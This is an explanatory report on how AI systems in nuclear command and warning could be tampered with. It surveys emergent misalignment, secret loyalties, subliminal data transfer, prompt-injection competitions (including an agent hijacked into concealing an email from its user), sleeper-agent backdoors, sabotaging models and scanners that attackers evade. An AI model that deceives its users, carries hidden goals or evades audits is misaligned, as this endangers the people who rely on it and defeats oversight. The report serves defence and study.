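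Later work has confirmed the effect but found it inconsistent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study's headline rate of 20% came from eight questions selected after the fact. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs. Those two had 235 and 671 billion weights, so large models may be more susceptible. Stopping the training early avoided the effect in five of the seven runs where it occurred and preserved at least 90% of the skill the training was meant to teach.

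Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but says its cause is contested. Cures may also be incomplete. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), another team found that three remedies reduced the misconduct, but some of it reappeared in particular contexts, much like a backdoor.

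Emergent misalignment is only a partial precedent for an attacker who wants to change a model's goals. It suggests that training on a limited set of examples can change a model's behaviour very broadly, but the model becomes badly behaved in general, which benefits nobody in particular and is easy to notice. An attacker with a specific aim could even cause a broader change by accident. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attacker who tries to make a model loyal to Kim Jong Un and ends up with one that supports authoritarian regimes in general, though it adds that published loyalty experiments have not found this kind of spillover.

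This could also happen without an attacker. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry might fine-tune a model to refuse fewer requests and accidentally produce one that deceives its users.

### Traits that pass through innocent-looking data

Data checks work only if something in the poisoned examples looks wrong. Subliminal learning, another discovery from 2025, shows that training data can pass on a trait without looking wrong. Cloud and colleagues took a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, it became fond of owls too. This worked only when both models had been made from the same base model.

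In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits could pass in this way. One teacher had a harmless backdoor that made it answer in French when it saw a trigger. A student trained on its number sequences, which contained neither the trigger nor any French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with the trigger and none without it. In another test, the teacher tended to cheat at a computer chess game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

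Dubiński and colleagues studied this partly because they worried that secret loyalties might spread unnoticed through data written by other models. They did not test a loyalty, and the student models always picked up less than the full trait, by an amount that depended heavily on the set-up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle, though it finds that related traits consistently pass in clusters. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a trait can also pass through the scores one model gives another during training, but they detected no transfer when the scoring model was built on a different base model.

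Attackers do not always need the teacher and student to share a base model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer by Draganov and colleagues (2026). A teacher from one model family passed on a liking for the United Kingdom to students from other families, even after the researchers had filtered out every overt reference to the country. An AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked still could not remove enough of the poisoned data to stop it. Liking a country is very different from planning to advance its interests, but the result makes data checks a less dependable defence than Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests.

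### Why one wrong response is enough

A general loyalty would be most useful to an attacker in a system with broad duties and many chances to act, such as an agent that helps run a government department. A missile-warning system has a much narrower job, but it can fail disastrously through a single output, by reporting a nonexistent attack or dismissing a real one. A system with launch authority could cause a disaster with one order. An attacker could cause any of these failures with a backdoor, without giving the system a new goal.

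Banerjee and Aarne give a military example of this kind, an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker, then malfunctions or fails to engage its target. The attacker needs only this one planted response from the drone, which has no loyalty to the enemy and no idea what the enemy wants.

An attacker who uses a simple backdoor must decide on the response long in advance and then get the trigger to the system at the right moment, perhaps in a crisis that nobody foresaw. A model with a general loyalty would be more dangerous because it could time its actions and adapt to events. But researchers have already demonstrated backdoors with fixed responses many times, in models both smaller and larger than Lamerton and Roger's.

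## Can a working AI system be taken over through what it reads or senses?

An attacker can take over some AI systems by controlling part of what they read, without access to their training data or weights. In two large public competitions, participants did this to every model they were given. Developers have since made their best models much harder to hijack this way, but not immune.

### Instructions and data in one stream

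An AI agent built on a language model receives standing instructions from its owner, a task from a user, and outside material that it fetches, such as emails, web pages or the output of other programs. All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and the model has learned to treat the parts differently, but nothing forces it to. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, assume that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from outside data. Anyone who writes some of the outside material can therefore add instructions, and the model may carry them out.

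Conventional software can avoid this problem. A database program can take a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so it never runs the name as a command. A language model has no such separation. According to Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that the problem may never be completely fixed.

Prompt injection is also harder to resist than a jailbreak. A model can respond to a jailbreak by refusing the user's request, because the user is the attacker. In prompt injection the user's request is legitimate, so the agent has to ignore the planted instruction while still using the material around it. An agent that stops whenever something looks suspicious is safe from hijacking, but an attacker can then stop it at will by planting suspicious text. In a nuclear command system, that would violate the "always" requirement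 that weapons work whenever their use is properly ordered.

### Deceiving a sensor

A model that only classifies radar tracks or infrared images takes no instructions, so a planted instruction has nothing to override. But an attacker can craft an input that makes the model detect something that isn't there or miss something that is.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why tricks like the doctored stop signs mentioned earlier work. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of similar size, and decides by the total. Changing one pixel by 1% makes almost no difference. Changing all of them by 1%, each in whichever direction pushes the total towards the wrong answer, moves the total 10,000 times as far. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically move it only about 100 times as far. A classifier can therefore cope well with noisy images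 in testing and still fail on a change a person would barely notice. Real models are more complicated than a weighted sum but have a similar weakness.

Fooling a model through a military sensor is harder than fooling it with an altered image file. Unless attackers have broken into the system, they can't edit its pixels. They have to change the scene or the signal in a way that still works as distance, angle and weather change. Armies have used decoys for centuries, and warning systems have raised false alarms with nobody trying to fool them. The new difficulty is that an input can make a model report a missile where a human would not see one. An officer might catch the error by examining the raw image, but would not if shown only the model's output.

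The United States seeks confirmation from both infrared and radar sensors, which helps because an attacker would have to deceive both in ways that agree. A model that merges the two readings into one verdict could weaken that protection if a strong false signal from one sensor can outweigh the other's reading.

Language models that accept images are vulnerable to both kinds of attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) notes that attackers can hide instructions even in the pixels of an image.

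### Two public competitions

The best public evidence on prompt injection comes from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. The agents used 22 models from leading developers, and the competitors didn't know which model each agent used. Forbidden acts included disclosing a patient's medical records and buying a gun for a 14-year-old.

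The competitors made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) produced a policy violation. Every model violated policy repeatedly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports success rates per session, which were higher, at 27.1% when attackers hid instructions in outside material and 5.7% when they typed to the agent directly. Only the hidden instructions count as hijacking here, because in the direct attacks the user was the attacker, so the total of 62,000 overstates the number of hijackings.

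Attacks that worked on one AI model often worked on others, especially those from the same developer. If one model is used to check another, the two may share a weakness, so the second model adds less protection than a second sensor that works on a different physical principle.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a later competition that included only hidden instructions. It added the requirement that the agent perform the harmful action without revealing the takeover in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who controlled the text of a marketing email in the same inbox, had to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary. The summary would look normal to the user, and a similar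 omission from an intelligence summary would be just as hard to notice.

In a large red-teaming competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents running on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. A program checked whether the agent had taken a forbidden action, and an AI judge usually scored how well the final answer hid it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), confirms that competitors hijacked every model at least once.

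Dziemian and colleagues regard the success rates they measured as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Competitors saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and few real attackers would know that much. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. In follow-up tests on one model, Kimi K2, 35% of a set of saved attacks succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it. But competitors had only one turn to succeed, whereas a real attacker might be able to manipulate an agent over several turns.

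### The models of autumn 2026

Newer models resist attacks much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% was the rate for a single attempt, so the two models did not do equally badly.) In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra failed to resist 0.21% of hidden-instruction attacks, down from 3.77%.

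The Gray Swan test reused attacks from earlier competitions. People who spent a month attacking Astra itself would probably find better ones. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have beaten defences whose designers had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

Progress has not been steady across the industry either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but even by its account Carbon is unusually hard to hijack, though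 still vulnerable.

### How repeated attempts add up

A low success rate gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the March study. Each attempt then has a 99.5% chance of failing, so the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts, that chance rises above 99%.

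Published results for two Claude models show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates for strong attacks on Opus 4.5. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports rates for its successor, Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's February 2026 system card.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
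|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The gap widens because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent is immune in 95% of situations and attacks work 10% of the time in the rest. The average success rate is again 0.5%, but even after 200 attempts the attacker succeeds in only about 5% of situations. Opus 4.5 showed some of this pattern in the second Gray Swan competition, where attackers broke it in only 13 of 37 scenarios. The setting also matters a great deal. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards, according to VentureBeat.

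Attempts can also depend on each other in the attacker's favor, because the attacker may learn from failures. In the second competition, successes against several models began to climb faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a good method and reused it. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how small risks accumulate, but it is a poor estimate of the risk to any particular system.

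### What a closed network changes

Competitors could try again immediately and see what the agent had done. An outsider attacking a closed military network has to get each attempt into something the system will read, usually can't see the result, and risks alerting the defenders every time. The outsider therefore gets fewer attempts and learns much less from each.

Results from He and colleagues, who trained small agents to resist prompt injection, suggest how much repeated tries and feedback help an attacker. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that ready-made attacks succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts on average, while attackers that kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of a set of difficult tasks. Some of that difference comes from the extra tries, and the tasks were not the same, so the results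 don't isolate the effect of feedback. But a closed network denies an outsider both the feedback and the repeated tries.

It does not keep out hostile material, though, because an intelligence or warning system has to take in reports and signals about an adversary, and the adversary can shape some of them. If the system uses an open-weight or commercial model, an attacker can also practise on another copy. That copy won't have the same instructions or surrounding software, which makes the practice less useful, but attacks do carry over between models. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 in the second competition worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Limiting the number of attempts also protects less when one success would be enough, as it might be for a system that reports missile launches.

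### Does training on more attacks help?

Developers commonly attack their own agents before release, a practice known as red-teaming, and train them on the attacks that worked. In November 2026, He and colleagues found that more successful attacks do not always make better training material.

Researchers compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They then tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks and recorded the worst result for each. Attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection on 47.5% of tasks, compared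 with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

He and colleagues favour repetition as the explanation. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it gets more reward by rewording that trick than by looking for another. An agent may then train on thousands of versions of a few attacks and remain vulnerable to the rest. When the team rewarded an attack tool for finding new methods, its collection covered unfamiliar attacks better. Agents trained with the team's full method, which also changed the defensive training, were much harder to hijack.

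The evidence for this comparison is thin. The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four set-ups, but 47.5% against 27.5% is only 19 tasks against 11, out of 40. In the other three set-ups the gap was one or two tasks, too small to mean much. Zorz adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Both copies had been trained, so the comparison doesn't show that training made an agent easier to hijack than before.

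OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find weaknesses at scale and used in training GPT-6 Astra. In contrast to the previous finding, Astra's results suggest that this kind of training can work well. The two findings are compatible if the variety of attacks used in training matters more than their number. A defence ministry buying an AI system would then learn little from a contractor's count of training attacks about how the system will handle an unfamiliar one.

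Training can also make an agent worse at its job. One version of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training and 15.5% afterwards. He and colleagues suspect that such agents learn to refuse or stop too readily, though their own method largely avoided the problem. Dziemian and colleagues also argue for defences outside the model, such as limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the parts of the system that choose its actions.

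### When the session ends

The effect of a prompt injection usually lasts only for the session in which the model reads the planted text. The injection doesn't change the model's weights, so the model behaves normally again if operators start a new session without that text. Starting a new session doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights.

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among four attacks that researchers demonstrated in July 2026. If a planted instruction gets into an agent's notes, the agent may read it again in later sessions, so operators have to clear the notes as well as end the session. Ending the session also doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, such as sending a file, changing a program or passing a false report to someone who acted on it.

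## Can tampering be found and undone?

Researchers can find many planted backdoors and disable some of them. Most methods need access to the model's weights or training data, and several fail against an attacker who has prepared for them. Ordinary testing doesn't need this access, but it is much worse at finding backdoors.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose evaluators run a missile-warning model on 3,000 test cases and it never fails. They can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about three divided by the number of tests, or 1 in 1,000, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three". If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the model would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of passing all 3,000 tests, and any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely.

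The lower the failure rate, the more tests evaluators need to support it. By testing alone, they would need about three billion tests without a failure to support a rate as low as one in a billion, the limit on premature detonation.

The rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in service. An attacker can make that assumption false by choosing a trigger that testers are very unlikely to include. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a three-token trigger could be any of 125 trillion sequences.

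*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier has built the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last few digits of the loan amount, guarantees approval. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but random checks will almost certainly miss this backdoor.

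### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Normal safety training may not remove a backdoor that developers haven't found. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and code with exploitable flaws when it stated the next. They then tried to remove this backdoor with three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to.

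The backdoor could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving their developers. It persisted in the latter even after further training taught them to skip the written reasoning.

Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Such a model stops misbehaving on the prompts its developers try, which improves its test results, but the real trigger still activates the backdoor.

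The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, as a hijacker would, so the common objection that it was planted does little to weaken a warning about hijacking. The objection does matter to the question of whether models will become deceptive by themselves, and Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment reveals little about what such models would look like. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker with access to the later stages of training could use the same method, though the trigger would appear in plain text in the training data, making the attack somewhat easier to detect. The more relevant limitation is that Hubinger's team controlled the training, as an insider or supplier might but most outsiders would not.

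### Reading a model's internal activity

The sleeper agents turned out to be easy to detect from their activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes a prompt. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers gave a model the question of whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations from a middle layer in both cases and subtracted one list from the other. The difference gives a direction, and the probe scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

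This simple probe scored 99.3% on AUROC, a standard measure. If the researchers paired a prompt that would set off the backdoor with one that would not, the first scored higher 99.3% of the time. They built the probe without any information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works before the model has written anything, so an operator could block the answer. On a model with no backdoor, the probe correctly found no such separation.

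The researchers were surprised that the probe worked so well, and suspected that the way they planted the backdoor had made it unusually easy to detect. Even among 1,000 random directions, the best scored 95.3%. An attacker who knew about probes might be able to plant a backdoor that is harder to detect.

Even a detector with a high AUROC can produce many false alarms. If operators set it to flag 1% of harmless inputs, and the system reads 10,000 reports a day, they will get about 100 false alarms. Staff in a nuclear command system would have to investigate each one, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, or get used to ignoring them.

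Recognising a trigger is also easier than disabling it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when they encountered a trigger. Many internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the language change. The researchers could suppress the change through other features, in the main channel that carries information between layers.

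### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model trained to pursue an objective and keep it secret. Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes giving AI agents the same challenge. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were essential. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

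In tests on their 56 altered models, Sheshadri and colleagues reached a different conclusion about tools. Their auditing agent identified the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the altered model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less. These rates come from a lenient test, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

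How a behaviour is planted may explain some of the disagreement. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behaviour through documents describing it, a method inspired by Marks and colleagues, and internal tools helped with some of those models. The best conversational tool succeeded on more than 80% of the document-trained models. But its advantage over ordinary conversation largely disappeared when models had learned from demonstrations and were then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A competent attacker would presumably choose the training that makes the behaviour harder to find. Lamerton and Roger's auditors likewise found nothing until they knew which politician their models favoured.

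The most encouraging result comes from a test of Anthropic's release procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A human researcher who reviewed its reports and some of the transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours, and was over 97% confident about each saboteur.

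Working alone, the AI auditor exposed only one of the three. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The saboteurs were also easier to catch because they had not been trained to hide and sometimes misbehaved outside Anthropic's work. The test supports human review of AI audits but provides little evidence about a model that misbehaves only in response to a rare signal.

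### Checking the training data

Auditors with access to the training data can search it for poisoned text, but the amount of data makes this difficult. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. If attackers need 250 documents to get through, they must plant 250,000, which would still make up less than 0.001% of the data. If the filter removes 99%, they would need to plant only 25,000.

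This calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than the largest one Souly and colleagues tested, which nobody has shown. But it also assumes that the filter never removes good text by mistake. Real filters do, so developers can't make them as strict as they like without harming the model.

A warning model trained only on a military's own sensor records would have far less data, so staff could realistically record where every example came from and examine many of them by hand.

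### Scanning for backdoors

Scanners search a finished model for signs of a trigger. Microsoft's scanner, introduced in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on three properties of altered models. They tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat fragments of them. Their internal activity and output change in a characteristic way when the trigger is present. A partial or garbled trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so a scanner doesn't have to guess the exact trigger. The scanner extracts memorised text, then ranks the fragments by how much they behave like triggers.

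*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 models are too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate. A scanner with a rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on them.

The scanner did less well on backdoors with varied output. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code. Microsoft tested it only on language models with up to 14 billion weights, so the results don't cover the kind of image-recognition models proposed for missile warning. The company recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

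Triggers that aren't fixed phrases may be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The paper tested the idea behind the scanner, not the complete scanner, but the result suggests that if the trigger is a situation, such as a particular kind of crisis, there could be little memorised text to find.

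Another scanner examines a model's weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tested it with two small language models and recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker prepared for the scan, it succeeded in 0 of 16 models. Khilar confirmed that the backdoor still worked every time in eight of those 16 models. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights, so a better scan might find them, but an attacker could then adapt to that scan too.

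Defenders of a warning system know what its worst outputs would be, so they could in principle start from a false report of an attack and work backwards to whatever would cause it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this approach on triggers with a meaning, such as a particular date. It worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Removing a backdoor

Newer methods for removing a backdoor target the parts of the model that carry it. Antipov (2026) describes three of them in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), written for the Russian security site SecurityLab.

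One method is for models customised with an adapter, a small add-on set of weights. It identifies the directions in the adapter through which the backdoor acts and removes them. This cut the attack's success rate from almost 100% to below 10% without retraining, and the model kept the skills it had gained from customisation.

Another method lets a model learn the backdoor during training but steers it into a separate block, which developers then switch off. In most tests on four families of models, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

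The last method is for defenders who don't know the trigger and have no clean copy of the model for comparison. They make several copies of the suspect model, plant a different backdoor in each, and see which internal components change every time. They then suppress those components in the original and retrain it briefly to restore its performance.

Even a 10% success rate for the backdoor would be far too high in a missile-warning system. Researchers can measure the fall from 100% to 10% because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. A ministry that has cleaned a suspect model doesn't know the trigger, so it can't check in the same way whether the removal worked.

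Defenders can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is possible for some tasks, using only the ability to run the model. Their methods build on the idea of working out the answer for one input from a model's answers on other, randomised inputs, so an attacker's carefully prepared input never reaches the model intact. The guarantee depends on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure, and it seems unlikely that anyone could show this for the task of judging whether a radar track is a missile.

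The methods make very different demands on the defender.

| Method | Access needed | Prior knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | Ability to run the model | Inputs likely to set off the behaviour |
| Probes | Internal activations as the model runs | None about the trigger |
| Audits | Conversation with the model; weights and training data can help greatly | None, but hints about the behaviour help |
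| Data checks | Training data | Some idea of what poison looks like |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | None, but it works best on fixed responses |
| Khilar's scan | Weights | None |
| Working backwards | Model internals | The harmful behaviour |
| Cleaning an adapter | The adapter's weights | That the model was customised with an adapter |
| Isolating a backdoor | Control of training | None about the trigger, but the separate block must be in place beforehand |
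| Planting test backdoors | Weights and the ability to retrain | None about the trigger |

A ministry that can use a supplier's model only over a network connection is limited to ordinary tests and conversational audits, unless its contract gives it more access.

### Backdoors that can't be found efficiently

Better tools won't necessarily find every backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient method, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. An efficient method is one whose computing time stays manageable as the model gets larger.

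Their first result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are practically impossible to forge without the secret key. The dishonest supplier builds in a hidden check that makes the model give the supplier's chosen answer whenever an input contains a valid signature, disguised as tiny changes to the input. Testers who can only run the model can't find even one input on which it differs from the original, however many they try, because they would have to forge a signature. The supplier can also make the backdoor survive further training.

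This result doesn't show that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone who examines the weights. The second result does, but only for two simple kinds of model. In that case, the supplier uses the agreed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. To detect the backdoor, an investigator with the weights and all the training data would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice.

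These two kinds of model are far simpler than today's large language models, and the cryptographic assumptions are widely trusted but unproven. The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, not how many attackers could build one. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable.

Kaneko (2026) has since proved something close to that in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels (the attached answers) of poisoned training examples. The model must then learn from those examples what counts as a trigger. A defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn.

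Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions did so with 85% to 93%. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, neither did better than guessing.

The defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and Kaneko's proof doesn't provide them. An existing tool could generate good enough examples from the altered model when the trigger combined up to eight separate strings, but usually failed with ten. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 using cryptographic functions in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In theory, therefore, suppliers and insiders pose the greatest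 danger.

### Preventing tampering in the first place

Because detection is unreliable, Banerjee and Aarne put much of their effort into making tampering harder to carry out and easier to trace, starting with the infrastructure that developers use to build and run models. No one person should be able to change a training set, alter a data filter or put a new model into service, and logs that nobody can edit should record who approved each step. Operators should regularly check that the running model still matches the approved file, which is a stronger safeguard than checking its signature once on delivery. Developers can also plant known bad examples to test their filters. If the examples get through, somebody may have tampered with the filters.

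Data records should show where each example came from, when the developer collected it and every change made since. If another model wrote the text, the records should identify that model, because traits can pass between related models through data that looks harmless. If someone later discovers poisoned data, these records help investigators find which models were trained on it.

Banerjee and Aarne also want auditors to examine a model's behaviour and weights repeatedly during training. If a suspicious change appears between two saved versions, investigators have a much shorter period of training to search. Banerjee and Aarne consider tests of behaviour alone inadequate for national security.

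These defences have practical drawbacks. A complete record of training would include the weights and data at every step, which would take an impractical amount of storage. Training also rarely gives exactly the same result twice, so auditors can't just repeat it and compare. Dividing the work so that few people understand the whole data filter slows developers down and gives those few more power. Banerjee and Aarne judge all of these defences to be seriously underdeveloped.

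They also recommend monitoring models in use and restricting what they can do, in case a compromised one goes undetected. Models from different developers should also check each other, because attackers may have compromised only one developer.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a ministry believes there is a 10% chance that someone has planted a backdoor in a model. Its scanner catches 87.8% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did for those that produce fixed responses, and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to about 1.3%. But the ministry can't tell whether the attacker has prepared for the scanner as thoroughly as in Khilar's second test, in which case a clean scan provides no information and the chance is still 10%.

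*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that Microsoft's scanner can't certify a large frontier model as clean. Detection often works, and a confirmed finding is a good reason to reject a model, but no public method can certify that a large model is clean.

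## How open to attack are nuclear command systems, and where is AI entering them?

No government has publicly reported an attacker taking control of a nuclear command system. But ordinary faults have made warning displays show false attacks several times, and official testers have used simple tools to break into other American weapon systems. Nearly all the public evidence concerns the United States. Most of the uses of AI in nuclear command that American officers describe are still only planned.

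### Three false alarms

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, analyses satellite and radar data and warns other command posts of missile attacks. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted how often its staff had to assess possible attacks. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, mostly about heat signals that looked a little like a launch. Another 147 dealt with possible threats to North America. Only four cases went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in the most senior officers, and none reached the level that brings in the President.

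Two of those four cases came from false data inside the warning system itself. In the first, on 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass attack that included more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. In a White House memorandum, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explains to President Carter that a test scenario had got into the live system, which automatically passed the warning to other command centres.

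NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that the warning was false, but within a minute officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. They also received data directly from some of the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. The officers formally judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

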